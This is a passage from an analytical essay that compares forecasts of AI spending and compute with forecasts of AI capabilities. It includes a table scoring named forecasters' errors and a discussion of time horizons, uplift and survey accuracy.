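| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video | Close | Make a festival-quality short film | Not done |
| Making games | Make a crude two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent text game or visual novel | Not done |
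| Mathematics | Solve the hardest 2026 Olympiad problem | Done | Write a paper for a top journal | Done "in spirit" |

She marked the mathematics paper "in spirit" because AI had settled more than a dozen open questions, but some readers doubted that AI could write up the results well enough for a journal.

Cotra concluded that AI was reaching such milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Her probabilities imply five successes by the end of the year, or three by mid-August if they came at an even rate. She counted three or four by then. That count is compatible with her estimate, but one disputed success determines whether AI was on schedule or a third ahead. She also noted that she had picked tasks that were easy to specify, which tend to be easier for AI.

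### Telling a 2028 forecast from a 2045 forecast

Suppose one forecaster expects AI to replace the researchers at a leading company by the end of 2028, and another expects this by the end of 2045. Both would expect benchmark scores, revenue, the share of code written by AI and METR's horizons on clean tasks to rise in 2027. The second forecaster may think that AI will soon do almost any task with a checkable answer, but will need many more years to develop judgement about what to research. Another tenfold rise in METR's main measure would be little evidence against that view.

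They would disagree more about work that needs judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But METR rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" on this task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The 2028 forecaster should expect that by the end of 2027 METR will use tests designed by models. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) describes Epoch AI's test on its own staff's work, which could serve the same purpose if Epoch AI repeats it each year with the same standard.

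The four-step method can also quantify two other indicators. For uplift, the assumed values are 2x in August 2026 and 20x at the milestone, which falls in either May 2028 or August 2045. For real work, the starting value is OpenAI's 80% horizon of about 12 minutes in October 2026. The assumed requirement for replacing researchers is a horizon of one month of work (about 167 hours), reached by the end of either 2028 or 2045.

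| Indicator | Expected by the 2028 forecaster | Expected by the 2045 forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Coding uplift, August 2027 | 6.3x | 2.2x |
| 80% horizon on real research tasks, October 2027 | 4.5 hours | 17 minutes |

The two uplift figures differ by a factor of about three, but present estimates run from 1.2x to 4x, so a survey or a small trial couldn't distinguish between them. The horizons on real work differ by a factor of 16, which even a rough measurement could detect. For a fair test, OpenAI would have to keep a fixed sample of tasks and rerun it with each new model. Its researchers will hand over harder work as the agents improve, so without a fixed sample the measured horizon could stay short while the agents become much more capable.

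## Forecasts of money and computing power compared with forecasts of capability

A fairer way to compare forecasts of inputs (money, chips and training compute) with forecasts of capabilities (what AI can do and by when) is to use ones that have already come due, and recent surveys have added many of these. A common verdict is that scaling forecasts got the inputs right and the capabilities wrong. Cotra's report seems to fit, because her forecast of a billion-dollar training run in 2025 was off by about a factor of two, while most forecasters now think 2050 is too late for transformative AI. However, a 2050 date can't be scored in 2026.

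### Surveys of short-range forecasts

In the AI 2025 survey, run by the website AI Digest, 421 people predicted where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes most of them as fairly junior people in AI. Half of the respondents expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

The median forecasts were almost exact on FrontierMath and RE-Bench, too high on SWE-bench Verified, and too low on OSWorld and on Cybench, a set of tasks from professional hacking competitions. Revenue was the biggest surprise. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

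An outdated baseline explains a little of this. The survey gave respondents a baseline of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the correct figure for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew 4.8x. Even tripling the correct baseline gives only $19.2 billion. Respondents were also overconfident about revenue. Only 58% of their 80% intervals contained the outcome, compared with 87% for SWE-bench.

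Cotra came third in the survey, but wrote on Planned Obsolescence that she had "completely bombed" the revenue question, for which she had forecast about $17 billion.

AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* introduced the AI 2026 survey, which adds a question on uplift. The survey closed in January, and its questions resolve after the end of the year. Cotra's own median forecasts for December 2026 were $110 billion for the three companies' annualised revenue and 169 for the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic and OpenAI together had passed $70 billion by July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September, so neither forecast looks far off.

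*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports answers collected between 20 April and 11 May from the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year panel of AI experts and superforecasters. The experts' median forecast for the longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, already close to the experts' year-end forecast.

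The same experts' median forecast for reaching an 80% horizon of eight hours was 2030. At the 3.6-month doubling time METR later measured for 50% horizons, a three-hour horizon would grow to eight hours in about five months.

### The errors side by side

In the table, the error is the larger of the prediction and the outcome, divided by the smaller. For benchmark scores, the error is calculated from the predicted and actual gains, because models had already achieved much of each score when the forecasts were made. The outcomes for algorithmic progress use an uncertain estimate of 3x a year.

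According to Fortune (2024), Amodei suggested in August 2023 that billion-dollar models would appear in 2024 and that "by 2025 we may have a $10 billion model." In *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?*, Hadshar forecast spending of $650 million on the largest training run by 2025, halfway between Cotra's conservative figure and her best guess.

The cost of the largest training run in 2024 is a rough estimate for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI assumes that 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips ran for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of those ranges gives about $400 million, the low ends give $130 million, and the high ends give $1.2 billion.

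| Forecast | Quantity | Predicted | Outcome | Error | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Spending and compute** | | | | | |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | Operations per second for $1,000, 2023 | 2 × 10^16 | about 1.2 × 10^15, even in 2026 | 17x | Too high |
| OpenAI's trend, 2018 | Largest run, mid-2026 | 5 × 10^30 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 10,000x | Too high |
| Cotra, 2020 | Cost of largest run, 2025 | $1 billion | about $500 million | 2x | Too high |
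| Kokotajlo, 2021 | Largest run, 2024 | 5 × 10^25 FLOP | about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP | 3x | Too low |
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | Cost of largest run, 2024 | $35 million | about $400 million | 11x | Too low |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | Cost of largest run, 2025 | about $550 million | about $500 million | 1.1x | Too high |
| Hadshar, 2023 | Cost of largest run, 2025 | $650 million | about $500 million | 1.3x | Too high |
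| Amodei, 2023 | Cost of largest run, 2025 | $10 billion | about $500 million | 20x | Too high |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Largest site, 2026 | 1 million H100-equivalents | 1.1 million | 1.1x | Too low |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | World AI investment, 2026 | $500 billion | close to $1 trillion | 2x | Too low |
| AI 2027, 2025 | World's AI chips, end of 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents | 20 million | 1.1x | Too low |
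| AI 2027, 2025 | Largest run, February 2026 | 4 × 10^27 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 8x | Too high |
| **Algorithmic progress** | | | | | |
| Cotra, 2020 | Efficiency gain, 2020 to 2025 | 3.7x | 240x | 65x | Too low |
| Kokotajlo, 2021 | Efficiency gain, 2020 to 2025 | 10x | 240x | 24x | Too low |
| Davidson, 2023 | Efficiency gain over two years | 1.7x | 9x | 5x | Too low |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Efficiency gain over two years | 10x | 9x | 1.1x | Too high |
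| **Benchmarks** | | | | | |
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% chance | Happened | Odds of 42 to 1 against | Too low |
| AI 2025 survey | RE-Bench | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1x | Too low |
| AI 2025 survey | SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% | 1.8x | Too high |
| AI 2025 survey | Cybench | 62% | 82% | 1.7x | Too low |
| AI 2025 survey | OSWorld | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4x | Too low |
| AI 2025 survey | FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0x | About right |
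| AI 2027, 2025 | SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | 5x | Too high |
| Cotra, 2026 | 50% time horizon, end of 2026 | 24 hours | 27 hours in November | 1.1x | Too low |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May | Not yet due | Probably too low |
| **Economic effects** | | | | | |
| AI 2025 survey | Three companies' annualised revenue | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 1.9x | Too low |
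| AI 2025 survey | Americans naming technology as the top problem | 2% | 0.6% | 3x | Too high |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | One company's AI revenue, mid-2026 | $100 billion | $60 billion at most in March | about 1.7x | Too high |
| AI 2027, 2025 | Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion | 1.1x | Too low |
| **AGI and related dates** | | | | | |
| Musk, 2024 | AI smarter than any person | End of 2025 | Not by December 2026 | At least 11 months | Too early |
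| Amodei, 2025 | AI writes 90% of Anthropic's code | September 2025 | 2026 | Several months | Too early |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Automated research intern | September 2026 | September 2026, on its own definition | None | On time |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | AGI | End of 2027 | Not yet due | | |
| Cotra, 2020 | Transformative AI | 2050 (median) | Not yet due | | |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | AGI | 2050 (median) | Not yet due | | |

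The raw errors in the table don't support the common verdict. The median error is about 2.5x for spending and compute and about 1.4x for the benchmark forecasts for which the table gives a ratio, and the largest error is for compute. But these forecasts aren't a random sample, and their time horizons differ widely. The AI 2025 respondents predicted benchmarks one year ahead. Cotra predicted spending five years ahead, and an error of 2x over five years amounts to about 15% a year. OpenAI's trend missed by a factor of about 3.2 per year.

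Algorithmic progress is also an input in the arrival-time formula, and three of the four forecasts of it did badly. People who say that forecasters got the inputs right usually leave it out. The outcomes for algorithmic progress are the least certain in the table, and if Gundlach's group is right, part of what forecasters missed was an effect of compute.

Several people have made good predictions of spending and chips two to five years ahead. Nobody has a comparable record of predicting when AI would replace a whole occupation, partly because most of the predicted dates haven't arrived yet.

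### Cases that count against the verdict

The 2022 tournament is the clearest counterexample. Its superforecasters had good records and were looking two years ahead, but they put the cost of the largest training run far too low. Kokotajlo, in a comment on *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?*, gives their median forecast for 2030 as $100 million and their 95th percentile as $250 million. Grok 4 cost more than $250 million in 2025.

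Forecasters in an earlier tournament made the opposite error. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions on AI progress from the forecasting site Metaculus, and 69 had resolved by June 2023. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) found no bias across all the questions, but forecasters had underestimated benchmarks and overestimated compute, and the difference was statistically significant. Some of the compute questions, however, were about the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, so those questions are a poor guide to how well people can forecast AI companies' spending.

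The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review that ends with predictions for the next year, has a similar record. If partial successes count as half, its forecasts scored 63% on research, 44% on hardware and 38% on investment. The last two groups contain only 12 forecasts, and many of the failures concerned particular deals, which are much harder to predict than total spending. The review's team also grades its own forecasts.

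Forecasts of total computing power have done better than forecasts of what companies would do with it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew from 386,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents during 2025. Yet GPT-5, which came out that August, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. AI 2027's forecast of chips likewise did better than its forecast of the largest training run. Anyone who inferred the size of the largest training run from total capacity would have been badly wrong about an input to capability forecasts.

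Errors about capability have also changed direction. In 2022 forecasters underestimated results on every AI benchmark that has since resolved. In 2025 both AI 2027 and the AI 2025 survey overestimated results on SWE-bench, but the survey's respondents still underestimated hacking and computer use. So forecasters had overcorrected on programming tests but not on AI in general.

Part of the change comes from who answered. The tournament's superforecasters were sceptical of rapid progress, whereas people who follow AI closely chose to take the survey. Recent news also affected the forecasts. Before OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, the survey's median forecast for FrontierMath was about 30% below the eventual score, but among people who answered after the announcement it was about 10% too high. Correcting for the previous year's bias could easily have made the next forecast worse.

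### Why some input forecasts did well

Trends with long, smooth records tend to be easier to forecast. Epoch AI's 2023 forecast extended a measured growth rate in spending and was accurate to within about 10% two years later. Revenue had a much shorter history, and the survey's respondents missed its acceleration. But a smooth record can mislead when it measures the wrong thing. Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress rested on seven years of steady improvement in image recognition, and OpenAI's 2018 trend was also smooth. In 2023 Hadshar, whose spending forecast was close, guessed that the computation needed for a given result would halve every 1.3 to 2.3 years. If efficiency improves threefold a year, it halves in under eight months.

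Companies announce data centres and order chips and power long before they use them, which helps forecasters predict computing power a year or two ahead. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI expects its capacity to reach the low double digits of gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Aschenbrenner could use such plans to forecast the largest site in 2026, and Dean could use them to forecast chip stocks. Cotra could not, because she was forecasting five years ahead and developers can build a site in under two years.

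**Investors who act on the forecasts.** If forecasts of large training runs persuade investors to pay for them, the forecasts are partly self-fulfilling. The investor "wake-up" in Davidson's model is slightly different, because those investors respond to what AI can already do. There is good evidence that companies respond to results. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and in April it signed multi-gigawatt deals with Amazon and Google. The evidence that published forecasts influenced investment is weaker. Aschenbrenner's fund shows that some investors act on them, but buying Nvidia shares is very different from ordering a data centre.

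Forecasts of money and computing power don't require a definition of intelligence, whereas forecasts of AGI clearly depend on how the question is worded. Hadshar reports that in a survey at the end of the 2022 tournament, about 26% of superforecasters put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 50% or more, but about 38% agreed that AGI would arise by the end of 2072. Among experts, the figures were 36% and 61%. The two extra years can't plausibly explain these differences. One of the tournament's questions for 2030 will resolve according to whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists.

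LEAP's fuller definition requires the system to outperform 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The panel still resolves the question by vote.

But some capability questions need no such definition. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked whether AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics.

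Questions about inputs such as spending can also be ambiguous. The State of AI Report predicted in 2023 that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model within a year. Its team graded this a miss but describes it as "then overtaken by events." Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026, and the most expensive run still costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Both accounts can be right if they count different things. Epoch AI found that research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the cost of developing earlier models. If the same shares applied to Grok 4, including staff would raise its cost from Epoch AI's estimate of $490 million to between $690 million and $960 million.

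A benchmark stops measuring progress once models solve nearly all of it. The AI 2025 respondents expected SWE-bench scores to approach that point, but they were too optimistic. Models had collectively solved 87% of the problems, but no single model had solved more than 81%. The tests also changed during the year. A major update to OSWorld in July altered most of its tasks, and about a tenth of the tasks use live data from the web. After publishing its analysis, Epoch AI raised the final OSWorld score from 66.3% to 72.6%, which doubled the survey's error in percentage points. OpenAI supplied the starting score for FrontierMath, but Epoch AI's own test of o3 gave a lower one. Problems like these can make forecasts look either too high or too low, so they can't explain a consistent bias.

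A forecast date for AGI depends on uncertain estimates of spending, chip prices, algorithms and the compute that AGI requires. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* explains how errors in such estimates build up. If a forecast multiplies five guesses, each off by about a factor of two in a random direction, the typical total error is about 4.7x, because some errors cancel. If all five errors go the same way, the total error is 32x. If one guess is off by a factor of a million, accuracy in the other four hardly helps.

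In this record, the number of steps in a forecast and how far ahead it looks seem to matter more than whether it is about money or ability. The AI 2025 benchmark forecasts were about capability, but they involved only one step over one year, and they did well. OpenAI's trend was about an input, but extending it over eight years required spending to keep growing almost tenfold a year, and it failed.

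### What accurate input forecasts can support

Suppose one forecaster expects AGI by 2030 and another by 2060, but both gave a 50% chance that the largest data centre would reach a gigawatt in 2026. When it did, the likelihood ratio between them was 1 to 1, so the result gave readers no reason to favour either forecaster.

Among real forecasters, too, long-term views seem to have little to do with short-term accuracy. In the AI 2025 survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 and people who expected them later predicted benchmark scores about equally well. The later group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.39). Epoch AI gives an example of how this can happen. Lifland, a co-author of AI 2027, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, differ by decades on when AGI will arrive, largely because Erdil thinks benchmarks are weaker evidence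 of how close it is. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on short-range questions and views on long-term risks.

Spending also shows what investors expect, and they can be wrong. Revenue is somewhat better evidence because customers pay for what AI already does for them. But a company may pay for a programming assistant for years and still need its programmers.

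Input forecasts help to counter scepticism based on slow growth in spending. Putting the superforecasters' figures into Cotra's model moved its median from 2050 to about 2090, mostly because the superforecasters expected spending to grow slowly. Spending grew quickly, so anyone who held a late date for that reason should now hold an earlier one. Someone who doubted that any affordable amount of compute would be enough has learned much less. Kokotajlo made this point about the tournament in 2023, when he wrote that its participants had forecast nearly everything in Cotra's model except the compute requirement, which he considered by far the most important part.

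A better comparison would use both kinds of forecast from the same people over the same period. LEAP may eventually provide one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a round of questions on AI research, company valuations and the construction of very large data centres. When those questions resolve, researchers can check whether the panelists who accurately forecast data centre construction also accurately forecast progress in AI research.
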